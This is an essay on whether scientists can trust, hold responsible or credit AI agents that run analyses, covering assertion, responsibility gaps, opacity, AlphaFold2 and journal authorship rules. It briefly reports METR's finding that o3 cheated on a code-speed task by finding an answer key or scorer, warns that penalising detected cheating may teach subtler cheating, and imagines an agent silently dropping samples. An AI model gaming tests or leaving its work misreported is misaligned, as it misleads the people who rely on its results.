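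An agent also has nothing of its own to repair the damage with. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) give the example of a user who told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its wrong answers had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, but it had no money to repay him. They compare such replies with the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology, in which the offender accepts blame, offers redress and keeps resisting temptations to repeat the offence. A chatbot can produce the words, but Magnus and colleagues argue that it lacks the kind of agency an apology requires.

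The imaginary bond would at least pay the user back. Suppose the arbitrator catches one misreport in ten. With $100,000 at risk, each misreport would cost the company an average of $10,000, so it has good reason to test the agent and turn away jobs that the agent does badly. But only people at the company would worry about losing the money. The agent would behave no differently unless someone trained it to protect the bond, and that could backfire, because the agent could also protect the bond by misreporting in ways that the arbitrator won't notice. METR warns that penalising models for the cheating a monitor detects may teach them to cheat more subtly.

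Developers can retrain an agent that misbehaves or withdraw it from use, but neither is punishment as most philosophers understand it. They take punishment to be a hardship that someone imposes on a wrongdoer because of the wrong, and that expresses blame. Retraining changes what a model will do in future, as recalibration changes a thermometer. Withdrawal protects users and looks a little like striking a doctor off the register, but any hardship falls on the company that loses the sales.

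Retraining and withdrawal are therefore better described as repair than as punishment. This would change if a system had interests that either could damage, but then its developers would also need to ask whether they were treating it fairly. Repair may also leave injured people dissatisfied. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that people harmed by robots will look for someone who deserves punishment and often find nobody suitable, which he called a "retribution gap". He worried that they would settle for a scapegoat.

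### Whether an agent can vouch for a claim

When the statistician tells the biologist that forty genes responded, he gives her his word. Some philosophers think this is what makes his statement an assertion. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, associates one version of the idea with C. S. Peirce. In that version, a speaker who asserts something accepts liability if it turns out to be false. Shapiro prefers a version associated with Robert Brandom, in which the speaker takes on a duty to defend the claim against challenges.

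Butlin and Viebahn argue that current AI systems cannot assert anything. An assertion has to come from something whose outputs have the function of describing the world. A model trained only to predict text does not meet this requirement, though one that developers have further trained to be correct may. The speaker must also be open to sanction, because assertion is a social practice with rules, and Butlin and Viebahn think every current model fails this second requirement. If they are right, the agent's report of forty genes looks like an assertion, but nobody has vouched for it.

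Williams and Bayne find this too strict. Chatbots defend their claims, give grounds for them and retract them under pressure, which is much of what people expect from someone making an assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about her day only partly understands her words, and losing credibility is not really bad for her, yet she is clearly on the way to asserting something. Williams and Bayne call both toddlers and chatbots "proto-asserters", without claiming that the two fall short in the same ways.

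Their view fits how people talk to chatbots, but it does not help the biologist much. A toddler's partial assertions are harmless because adults don't plan a year of work around them. To rely on a claim as someone's word, she needs a speaker who stands to lose by being wrong, and this is the part of assertion that proto-asserters lack.

A different approach treats the agent as speaking for someone else, as the daughter does when she buys flour. This works if a police department sends out traffic fines written by an AI system and takes responsibility for every one. Williams and Bayne object that usually no person or organisation takes such responsibility for the particular claims of a general-purpose chatbot. When the biologist asks about the forty genes, the chatbot is not speaking for its developer, who has not seen them, or for the biologist, who is the one asking.

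The biologist can still ask many of the questions she would ask about a human witness. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) accepts that AI systems probably lack the intentions that testimony usually requires, but recommends reasoning about them as if they were testifiers where the comparison helps. For example, the biologist could compare the agent's past accuracy with a rival system's, as she would with two experts. The comparison stops helping when she asks what the agent risked by giving her the list.

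### The responsibility gap

According to Nickel, ultimate responsibility for what machines say lies with people or companies, "or with nobody at all". In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that "nobody" would often be the right answer. He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine has that control, and so does an operator who has read the manual. But a machine that keeps learning follows rules that nobody wrote and its maker cannot predict. Blaming the maker or the operator would then be unfair, and there would be no point in blaming the machine. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

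The missing samples seem to fit Matthias's description. No engineer wrote a rule for dropping them, and the biologist was asleep. But people can be responsible for an outcome even if nobody could have predicted it exactly. A dog's owner can't tell which visitor it will bite, but she knows that dogs bite and can keep it on a lead. Similarly, the biologist knew that agents sometimes discard data and could have told hers to list every exclusion. The developer could have tested how often the agent discarded data. Matthias's argument is strongest where everyone took reasonable precautions and something went wrong anyway.

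Daniel Tigard argued in a 2021 article that there is no such gap even then. He treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices, and blaming a person who had control is only one of them. People can demand an explanation from someone who does not deserve blame, or ask them to put things right. They can also correct or restrict the machine. Tigard is right that these responses remain available, and for many errors they are enough. But correcting the machine afterwards does not give the biologist a contributor who had reason to be careful in the first place.

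Companies raised a similar problem long before AI did. In March 1987 the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry blamed sloppiness at every level of the company. But a manslaughter case against the company collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors could not show that any one senior person was guilty of manslaughter. Christian List and Philip Pettit used the disaster in their 2011 book *Group Agency* to argue that an organisation can itself be responsible, in addition to its members.

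List extended the argument to AI in 2021. He argued that groups and AI systems are both non-human agents, and that both could be responsible for what they do under certain conditions. An AI system would need not only to pursue goals but also to make moral judgements about its options and act on them. List proposed that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to work as moral agents in this sense, or if someone else has agreed in advance to take on the liability.

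A company can make judgements and respond to penalties because it has people in it, which weakens the comparison with AI. An AI system would have to do both without people, and o3's answers to METR suggest how hard that is. It could judge that its plan was not what the user wanted, but it still cheated. For now, agreeing in advance who will be liable is the more practical half of List's proposal. If the agent's developer had accepted liability for the forty genes, the biologist could recover some money for her lost year, but she might never find out why the three samples were missing.

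## Does dependence on AI break the network of trust?

Even if a developer accepted liability for the forty genes, it might be unable to tell the biologist why her samples went missing, because perhaps nobody there knows. Koskinen argues that this kind of ignorance separates AI from the instruments scientists already use. Her argument applies to any system whose workings nobody can follow.

### Why ordinary instruments caused no trouble

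The biologist cannot explain how her DNA sequencer works either, but if its readings look odd, she can call the manufacturer, and an engineer there can tell her what the machine does and why its designers chose their error thresholds. Koskinen compares this with crossing a bridge, where people trust the engineers and builders rather than the bridge. She calls the position that science requires trust between responsible people the "necessary trust view". Its defenders have written little about instruments because depending on an instrument seemed to be another way of depending on people.

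In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that computer simulations were different. As Koskinen explains, he distinguished two kinds of opacity. A process is opaque to someone who does not know everything relevant to how it reaches its results. The sequencer is opaque to the biologist in this sense, but she could learn how it works. A process is essentially opaque to someone who could never know everything relevant, given the kind of being they are. Simulations can be essentially opaque to people because they can perform more calculations in a second than a person could follow in a lifetime.

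Humphreys defined essential opacity relative to a particular knower, so a process could be essentially opaque to one being and clear to another. Boge and Paul Grünke later added "fundamental" opacity, for processes that nobody can know completely. Koskinen's argument works only if no human understands the system, because otherwise a biologist using it could trust the person who did. She thinks many current AI applications are black boxes even to their developers.

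One of her examples is a small round sticker in psychedelic colours, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers report a toaster almost regardless of what else is in the picture. They believe it works because a classifier learns to pick out the most conspicuous item in an image, and the sticker is more conspicuous than any real object. Their explanation is plausible, but the sequencer's engineer could explain that machine with more certainty.

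### The argument in steps

Koskinen's argument has four premises:

1. Scientists who collaborate depend on work that they could not check even if they had the time, as Hardwig showed.
2. Such dependence is acceptable only if it leads back to someone who understands the work and can take responsibility for it.
3. Nobody understands the work of an essentially opaque AI system in this way, including its developers.
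4. Scientists now depend on such systems to justify some of their results.

If all four are true, some of today's science rests on a kind of dependence that the accepted account of trust rules out. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of trust in AI-based science, not that scientists should stop using AI.

She accepts one exception, which she credits to Eamon Duede. If scientists use an opaque system only to think of hypotheses, which they then test by other means, its opacity does no harm. The biologist's list only partly fits this exception. Her experiments will test the forty genes, so the false ones should eventually drop out, but by then she will have spent a year on them. She will never test the genes that the agent wrongly left out. And if she publishes the list as a finding in its own right, she is using the agent to justify a claim.

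The fourth premise also covers less of science than it may seem to. In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) points out that many AI systems are not opaque. A decision tree, for example, is a series of yes-or-no questions that anyone can read. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls it a myth that accuracy always requires giving up transparency. With well-organised data, simple models often do as well as complex ones. But nobody has built a transparent system that can plan and carry out a whole analysis overnight, so this reply doesn't help with agents.

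### Must anyone understand the system?

Peters mainly objects to the second premise, that someone has to understand the work. He thinks "taking responsibility" for a system can mean knowing everything relevant to how it computes its output or, less demandingly, being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. No developer of an opaque system can meet the first standard, but many can meet the second, and Peters thinks that is all the necessary trust view requires.

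The first of his two cases is that parents answer for the damage a three-year-old does, although they may have no idea why the child did it and the child's brain is more complex than any AI system. This shows that people can owe compensation for something they don't understand, but not that they can vouch for it. A parent who pays for a broken window would not rely on the child's account of how it broke for anything important.

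The other case is harder to answer. Suppose a human researcher classifies the images instead of a machine. Nobody, including her, fully understands what happens in her mind when she does this, as the shoppers with their stockings suggest. If responsibility required full understanding, she could not take responsibility for her own work, which is absurd.

Koskinen argues that in science, the justification of a claim does not depend on the thoughts that led to it. A mathematician may get the idea for a proof in a dream, but her colleagues only need to check the proof. When an opaque classifier labels an image, people may have nothing like a proof to check, only the label and a rough reconstruction of how the system reached it.

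She developed the point in a 2024 response, which Peters (2024) quotes at length in *Living with Uncertainty*. She argued that somebody must be able to explain, on request, the basis of the classifications and the criteria for individual cases. Otherwise nobody can guarantee that the value judgements built into the classifications are acceptable. In her view, tools that try to explain an opaque system after the fact do not meet this standard. She also denied that her position excused developers, whom she held morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for releasing tools for which they cannot take "informed epistemic responsibility".

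Peters replies with a dilemma. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to plaques in a particular region, mentions her training on thousands of scans and says her past diagnoses have been highly accurate. If that is enough, an AI system with good explanatory tools could in principle offer the same. If it is not enough, because it leaves out what really went on in her head, no human expert can meet the standard either.

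The tools he has in mind include LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each feature of an input contributed to the output. LIME does this by varying the input slightly and recording how the output changes. In 2016 its inventors, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. They showed its results to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten said they trusted it at first, but only three did after seeing which parts of the pictures it used.

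The tools can also mislead. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race but not on the slightly odd inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the tools attributed the classifiers' decisions to harmless features. Peters cites this work and accepts that no single method is foolproof. He recommends using several, and masking the features they highlight to see whether the system's performance drops.

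Peters is right that nobody needs to understand everything, but the neuroradiologist gives her colleagues a reason they can dispute, which a heat map does not. When she points to the plaques, another radiologist can look at the scan and argue that they are not plaques, or that healthy people of that age often have them. A heat map over the same region shows that the classifier was sensitive to something there, which could be the plaques or a flaw in the scanner. Her training and accuracy are evidence that she is usually right, rather than reasons for this patient's diagnosis, and there can be evidence of that kind for an AI system too.

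Peters protests that he never said reliability was sufficient. He also wants independent experts to validate the system, scientists to help design it, developers to monitor it, and its explanations to be faithful enough for the purpose. He suggests that trust comes in degrees, and that AI-based research might deserve somewhat less of it than purely human research. His conditions are sensible, but he conceded in his first reply that developers and scientists had not yet agreed on the rules and audits that would enforce them.

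### When a good record is enough

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek would replace the second premise altogether. In a 2018 article they argued that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. As Koskinen reports, they name four kinds of evidence for this:

- methods for verifying and validating the simulation
- tests of whether its results hold up when its assumptions change
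- its history of successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

Koskinen objects that they do not distinguish trust from reliance or ask who is responsible for the results. The objection shows that their account conflicts with the necessary trust view, but not which of the two is wrong.

The early history of the telescope gives Durán and Formanek some support. When Galileo demonstrated his in Bologna in April 1610, a young scholar named Martin Horky wrote to Johannes Kepler that it worked wonderfully on earth but gave false images of the heavens, showing single stars as double. Nobody could yet properly explain how the instrument formed images, and Kepler did not publish his theory until 1611. By then, Jesuit astronomers in Rome had seen Jupiter's moons through their own telescopes. They had good grounds to rely on the instrument before anyone understood how it worked, though its opacity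 was of a kind that further study could remove.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, gives a modern counterexample in which further study may never produce full understanding. AlphaFold2 is a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Nobody can fully say what it learned during training, yet biologists worldwide depend on it. Ortmann argues that they don't need anyone who understands AlphaFold2, only convincing evidence that it is reliable in the context where they use it, gathered properly by trustworthy researchers.

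The evidence for AlphaFold2's accuracy is unusually good. Every two years, the organisers of a competition called CASP collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Entrants predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. In 2020 AlphaFold2's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entrant's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

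Ortmann's reply amends the second premise. Dependence still has to lead back to responsible people, but those people need to understand the test rather than the system. If CASP's assessors had leaked the answers, biologists could blame them. The amended premise suits AlphaFold2 because we can measure how far a predicted atom is from the right place, and few value judgements are hidden in the output.

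The evidence for AlphaFold's reliability is still limited, because experimenters will never test most of the more than 200 million predicted structures in its public database. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data and found serious errors in about 10% of the parts to which AlphaFold had given its highest confidence scores. Knowing an error rate like this lets biologists allow for it when they use the predictions.

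Philosophers disagree about what to call an untested prediction from such a system. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), three claims cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions count as scientific knowledge only if they follow from established principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper accepts the first two and rejects the third. Duede also accepts that scientists can be justified in believing deep-learning models are reliable, but argues that their justification is of a philosophically new kind.

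### Science without trust

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, goes further and argues that scientists need not trust even one another. By his own definitions, a scientist who trusts a colleague's report thinks and acts on the assumption that the colleague has good reasons for it, while one who relies on the report assumes only that the colleague can have good reasons and is trying to.

Machery argues that scientists can act on one another's reports while suspending judgement about whether they are true. He uses an example from baseball. Ty Cobb, one of the best hitters in history, had a career average of .366, so he failed nearly two times in three. No sensible manager would have bet at even odds that Cobb would get a hit, but any manager would have put him in the team.

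Baier distinguished trust from reliance differently, by whether one depends on another person's goodwill. Machery acknowledges her distinction but sets it aside because he is interested only in whether reports have good reasons behind them. But a scientist who "relies" on a colleague in Machery's sense still assumes that the colleague is honestly trying. If the colleague is inventing data, most people would say that he has betrayed her. Machery shows that science can do without the assumption that colleagues succeed, but this doesn't refute most of Koskinen's second premise.

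His account also fits AI agents less well than it first appears. An agent can have a track record, and the biologist could reasonably act on its list if she knew that thirty of every forty genes it reports turn out to be real. It is less clear that she may assume the agent is trying to give her good reasons. When METR's testers asked o3 for fast code, it tried to get a high score by means other than making the code faster.

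Machery's slogan is "Rely on, and verify." He quotes a senior scientist, Rosalind Coleman, who stopped reviewing a postdoc's original data after his first exciting results and later learned that the postdoc had fabricated data. Coleman could have kept checking the data, but the biologist lacks the expertise to verify her list of genes. She could still hedge by testing five of them before spending a year on all forty.

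### The scientist and the machine as one agent

Some philosophers think that tools can become part of a person's mind. If a scientist and her AI system formed a single agent, she might take responsibility for the whole, just as she takes responsibility for conclusions that depend on her memory, which she doesn't understand either. That would get around the third premise, because she wouldn't have to understand every part of herself to be responsible. Koskinen examines three versions of this idea.

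Ronald Giere accepted that thinking can be spread across people and machines. The Hubble Space Telescope is part of a large system of instruments, computers and astronomers that produces knowledge no astronomer could produce alone. But Giere denied that the system is an agent, because only the people in it can deserve praise or blame. His view works for Hubble, where somebody has the job of understanding each piece of equipment. Koskinen points out that nobody can understand an opaque classifier in this way.

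Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard accept that a person and a tool can form an extended agent, as long as the person is in a position to respond if something goes wrong. A scientist will notice if her classifier calls a seagull a toaster, but she may well miss a subtler mistake, so Koskinen thinks she does not meet their condition. The biologist whose agent drops three samples while she is asleep is even further from meeting it.

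Andy Clark drops the monitoring condition. He argues that people do not monitor their own memories, so a tool that is really part of someone's mind should not need monitoring either. This argument could cover opaque AI, but Clark and David Chalmers originally required that people accept information from such a tool more or less automatically, and careful scientists do not treat AI that way. They do not even treat memory that way when it counts as evidence. Koskinen observes that historians know how badly memory can fail and will not accept a recollection without question.

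Treating the biologist and her AI agent as a single agent may settle whom to blame, but it doesn't give her colleagues anyone who can explain the missing samples.

### From a predictor to an agent

Ortmann's reply is the most promising of these objections, but AlphaFold2 is an easy case because it does one job and CASP's assessors can check its results against known answers. Many of the choices that the biologist's agent makes have no known answer to check against. In a study published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had made different but mostly defensible choices about how to analyse the data, and no assessor could have marked those choices right or wrong.

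The biologist also can't infer much about a long analysis from an agent's good record on single steps. Suppose an analysis takes 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will get all 50 right only about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). The true figure could be higher, because agents catch some of their own mistakes, or lower, because one mistake can cause others.

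AlphaFold2 also could not search for CASP's answers. An agent with access to files and the internet may find an answer key or the code that scores it, as o3 did, and its record then reflects cheating rather than ability. Horky's complaint about the telescope is reasonable here too, because an agent that does well on tidy test problems may do badly on a real laboratory's messy data.

*Foundation models for research* (Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven, 2025) describes a related difficulty. When a small model learns from a single set of experiments, scientists can say fairly precisely what they are relying on. This is harder with a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model on which most agents run. It learns from the work of a vast number of people who themselves trusted colleagues and relied on instruments, and developers decide which of those sources to include.

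However, an agent is easier to check than AlphaFold2 in one respect. It provides the code for its analysis, which a competent statistician can read and rerun. By Koskinen's standard, this could be a public justification that does not depend on how the agent came up with the analysis. If so, her third premise is false for the finished analysis, because someone can understand the work without understanding the system that produced it.

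The finished code may not show what else the agent tried. If the drug did nothing and the agent ran 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64%. A statistician who saw only the analysis that found an effect would find nothing wrong with it. A complete log would show the other 19, but somebody would have to read it. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) describes opacity as being unable to follow the steps in time to help whoever has to decide, and an agent's log can be opaque in this way even if it is written in plain English.

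The biologist could also run her own small version of CASP. With a statistician's help, she could shuffle the labels that say which samples received the drug and give the agent the shuffled data several times. Nearly every gene it reported from these data would be a false alarm. She could also add artificial genes with a known response and count how many the agent found. These tests would cover the whole chain of choices on her own kind of data, so Ortmann's reply does apply to an agent when someone can build a fair test of the whole job. The tests would not settle the value judgements in the analysis, so she would still have to state the most important ones in her instructions.

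Bruynseels and colleagues conclude that people should rely on AI agents but reserve trust for human beings and their organisations, so that everyone knows who is responsible. They discuss Katherine Hawley's account of trust, in which trusting someone to do something means believing she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. Passengers can trust a pilot in this sense without believing she cares about them personally. The biologist could likewise trust a company that had committed to testing its agent on data like hers, but she would first have to find one willing to make that commitment.

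### Building trustworthiness into agents

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, want developers to build agents that deserve trust. They adopt what philosophers call a functionalist view, on which an agent that reliably behaves as an honest expert would can do the expert's job, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. They ask for three properties:

- Competence: the agent passes tests that experts supervise in its field, and can tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation.
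- Falsifiability: it provides an audit trail of its evidence, tools and criteria, and states what would show its conclusion to be wrong.
- Epistemic virtue: it avoids false statements, admits the limits of its knowledge and revises its conclusions when the evidence changes.

Marchal and colleagues also recognise that human experts are credible partly because of the institutions around them. They propose cryptographic credentials that identify an agent's developer, model version and main training data, along with signed records of who authorised its work. Agents would log their exchanges in a standard format, so that if two disagreed, a third could examine the logs and adjudicate. For the public, they want open procedures for correcting errors and retracting false outputs.

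This would help the biologist a lot. The audit trail should list the three missing samples and the agent's reasons for dropping them. She could check the credentials to see whether the model she used was the one that had passed the tests. And if she could see from the report that its conclusion depended on those samples, she would know what to ask a statistician to check first.

Much of the proposal depends on techniques that do not yet exist. Marchal and colleagues accept that models' written reasoning may be a rationalisation after the fact, and that methods for tracing what happens inside a model may not work on the largest ones. They cite evidence that people sometimes rely too heavily on a system just because it offers explanations. They also accept that records of origin show who made something but do not guarantee that the agent is trustworthy. The adjudicating agent has the same weakness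 as the agents it judges, because the biologist would have to rely on it too, much as Hardwig's layman had to rely on a second expert to vouch for the first.

The proposal offers less guidance on who should answer for a mistake when an agent has passed its tests and kept good records. The signed records would identify whoever authorised the work, which in this case is the biologist, who gave the agent its instructions before going to bed.

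## Who signs for work that an agent did

The agent dropped the samples, wrote the code and drafted the methods section, but the biologist cannot list it as an author if she writes a paper about her forty genes. Almost all major journals and publishers forbid this. They argue that an author makes a promise to readers, which an AI system cannot do.

### What an author's signature promises

According to *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, the philosopher Michel Foucault thought that texts acquired real authors when authorities wanted somebody to punish for them. Journals also need an identifiable author, so that they know whom to ask when something in a paper looks wrong.

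Medical journals, and many others, follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, and an author must meet all of them:

1. Substantial contributions to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. Drafting the work or "reviewing it critically for important intellectual content".
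3. Final approval of the version to be published.
4. "Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work", which means ensuring that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

Authors should know which co-author is responsible for which part, and trust the integrity of one another's work. People who only raised money or corrected the English belong in the acknowledgements. One corresponding author deals with the journal and should stay available after publication to answer critics and supply data.

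The fourth condition, which the ICMJE added in 2013, partly answers the question the Bell Labs committee left open about Batlogg. Under it, he would not have had to watch every measurement, but once other laboratories failed to repeat the results, he would have had to make sure someone found out why.

An agent that analysed the data and drafted the text could arguably meet the first two conditions, but it fails the other two. The ICMJE excludes chatbots because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, took the same position soon after several papers had named ChatGPT as a co-author. COPE (2023) states that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a submission and, because they are not legal entities, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. The human authors are fully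 responsible for the manuscript, including any part a tool produced.

The legal reason is the weaker one, because a legislature could give AI systems a legal status like that of companies. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) doubt that legal status would make an AI agent fit to be an author. They argue that approving a paper for publication is a form of consent, and that only a moral agent, which can choose based on its own values, can consent.

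### When no author can answer for the whole paper

In 2015 the two largest experiments at the CERN particle physics laboratory, ATLAS and CMS, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson. The paper had 5,154 authors, and 24 of its 33 pages listed them and their institutions. Physicists qualify for the ATLAS author list by doing technical work for the experiment, and their names go on its physics papers by default. Someone who had spent years on the detector's cooling system could hardly have defended the statistical method that combined the two experiments' data.

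Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Quill Kukla called such work "radically collaborative" in a 2014 article. They argued that it creates a crisis of accountability, because people with different expertise and conflicting interests make the choices that shape a result. They wanted collaborations to build models of their own social workings that show how members' interests and values might have affected the findings.

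Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, turns this into an objection to COPE's rule. He takes COPE to mean that authors must be answerable for a paper, able to assert its conclusions and stand behind its methods. AI systems can't do that, but neither can many of the people whom journals already accept as authors. In some medical research, no one understands both the overall argument and how each part supports it. If journals don't exclude those people, they cannot consistently exclude an AI system for the same failing. Levy sees three ways out:

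- Journals could stop requiring accountability and credit anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution. AI systems could then be authors, and some already should be.
- Journals could enforce the ICMJE's conditions strictly and give everyone else a lesser status, "authorship-lite". Many of the most important papers would then have no authors.
- Journals could require authors to be accountable only for their own contributions. Most current authors would qualify, but AI systems would not, because they cannot take responsibility even for their own part.

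The last option changes current practice least. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* recommends something similar, but adds that at least some authors must make sure questions about any part of the work are answered.

Levy considers whether the ICMJE's fourth condition might already mean no more than this. He thinks that reading is too weak, since a research coordinator with no part in the science could satisfy it by arranging an investigation. But an author must meet all four conditions, and such a coordinator would fail the first. The modest reading therefore seems workable. If another laboratory fails to repeat the result three years later, someone has to find the data, answer the letters and perhaps request a retraction, and the cooling engineer can at least make sure that the right colleague does so. The reading still excludes agents, because a company could keep an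 agent running to deal with queries but nobody could hold the agent to that duty.

Contribution statements make this division of responsibility practical. Many journals now publish a list of who did what, often using a standard set of 14 roles called CRediT. A reader who doubts the statistics can then see whom to ask. The ICMJE strongly encourages such statements but notes that they don't settle how much work makes someone an author.

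When the statistician analysed the biologist's data, his name would have gone beside "formal analysis". Now that an agent does the analysis, she has to leave that role empty or enter her own name. ATLAS and CMS divide responsibility among thousands of people, most of whom can answer for some part of the work. Nobody can answer for the agent's part unless a human takes responsibility for it, so Levy's comparison with large collaborations does not improve the agent's position.

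### A person behind every claim

*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) develops Levy's last option. An author needs what Mirończuk calls "authorial warrant", the capacity to understand, justify and defend the particular claims in their contribution. No one needs warrant for the whole paper, but some human contributor must have it for each claim that an AI system's output has shaped.

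Mirończuk distinguishes routine delegation, such as formatting, from "cognitive delegation", in which the output determines something of substance. The same tool can be used for either. If a model collects possible references and the author judges each one herself, the delegation is routine. It becomes cognitive if she lets the model's list determine which studies count. The exclusion of three samples by the biologist's agent is a typical case of cognitive delegation. Mirończuk allows cognitive delegation if someone evaluates the result in a way that suits the task, for example by testing code against reference data or comparing an interpretation with alternatives.

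He says that a model can never have warrant because it cannot understand, justify or defend a claim. That is open to dispute. Williams and Bayne observed that chatbots do defend their claims, and an agent might explain its analysis better than a tired author would. He also argues that a model is not the kind of thing that can bear responsibility, however good its explanations are, which is harder to dispute.

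Mirończuk does not require authors to be able to do everything they delegate, and warrant would be of little use if they had to be. Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026) agree in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*. They require a researcher to understand the essential chain of evidence and reasoning and be ready to defend or reconsider it, but not to rediscover each step.

Some mathematical results are clearly much easier to check than to find. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not a prime number by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays", but a patient schoolchild can do the multiplication in an afternoon. If an agent had supplied the factors, an author who did the multiplication would have been fully justified in making the claim.

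Signing for a long proof is similar but takes more effort. A mathematician who has followed every step, and can say where the argument would fail without one of its assumptions, can sign for the theorem even if she would never have thought of the proof. If software checked the steps, she must still confirm that the formal statement means what the paper says. Checking the proof does not justify claiming that it is new, because the agent may have reproduced somebody else's argument, and she would need to know the literature to recognise it.

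A data analysis is harder to sign for. Suppose a statistician reads the agent's code, reruns it and gets the same forty genes. He can defend the claim that this method, applied to these samples, picks out these genes. The paper will probably claim that the drug affects the genes. To defend that claim, he also needs to read the log to learn why the agent dropped three samples and how many other analyses it tried first. The biologist, who cannot follow the code, can defend neither claim. She could invite the statistician to check the work and become a co-author, or she could publish only the genes that her own experiments confirm.

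An author can also be sincerely wrong about what she has checked. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 15 researchers were asked to think aloud while they used AI tools to explore and summarise literature. The tools' confident tone made it harder for the participants to tell which outputs needed the most scrutiny. The study was small, eleven of the participants were doctoral students, and they used search and summary tools rather than agents that run whole projects. An author who signs an agent's report has many more places to overlook an error.

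Mirończuk suggests questioning authors while they have no access to a model, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether this reliably reveals who has warrant.

### When people have done too little to be authors

Resnik and colleagues imagine a scientist who gives an agent a project and returns two weeks later to find that it has collected and analysed the data and drafted a paper. She reads the draft, makes some revisions and sends it to a journal. She may not have contributed enough to meet the ICMJE's first condition for authorship, and the agent cannot meet the fourth, so the paper may have no eligible author.

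Resnik and colleagues reply that people should be substantially involved from the start, treating the agent like a graduate student who will make mistakes. If it is too late for that, someone could audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat an experiment. This could easily become a formality, with people doing small tasks to earn a place on the byline. A real audit would still be useful, because it would give the auditor good reason to believe the claims they had checked.

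Agents4Science, a conference that James Zou of Stanford University and his colleagues held online in October 2025, took the opposite approach and required an AI system as first author of every paper. People could be co-authors, and they had to report how much of the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing came from AI. The organisers wanted authors to disclose AI work that they had reason to hide elsewhere. AI systems reviewed the submissions, and human experts then assessed the highest-ranked ones. The conference received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48.

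Min Min Fong, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with an AI system on a study of towing fees in San Francisco. The system sped up the computing but got the date a rule took effect wrong, an error she found by checking the source. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed some of the papers, thought them technically correct but neither interesting nor important. The first-author rule gave readers a better idea of who had done the work, but a human co-author still caught the wrong date and would have had to answer for it if she had missed it.

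Researchers can disclose an agent's work without listing the agent as an author. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each research agent a tracking number, which papers would cite. If one version of an agent kept making the same kind of error, other researchers could then find every paper it had worked on. Laboratories already track equipment by serial number without crediting it as an author.

### What disclosure rules achieve

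Most journals only ask authors to say what AI did. The ICMJE wants authors to report AI help with writing in the acknowledgements, and help with data collection, analysis or figures in the methods. In its January 2026 guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the ICMJE asks users to name the tool and its purpose.

Very few authors comply with journals' rules on disclosing AI use, according to He and Bu (2025) in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*. They collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 and found that about 70% had rules on authors' use of AI. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and 2 allowed it without disclosure. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing, and found such statements in 76 papers, or about 0.1%.

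The study estimated actual AI use by comparing the adjectives in more than five million abstracts with those typical of human and AI-written text. This method can estimate AI use across a large group of papers but cannot identify individual ones. By the first quarter of 2025, the disclosure rate had risen to 0.43%. Estimated use was about 40 times that rate, which implies that roughly 17% of papers showed signs of AI writing. Estimated use grew as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one.

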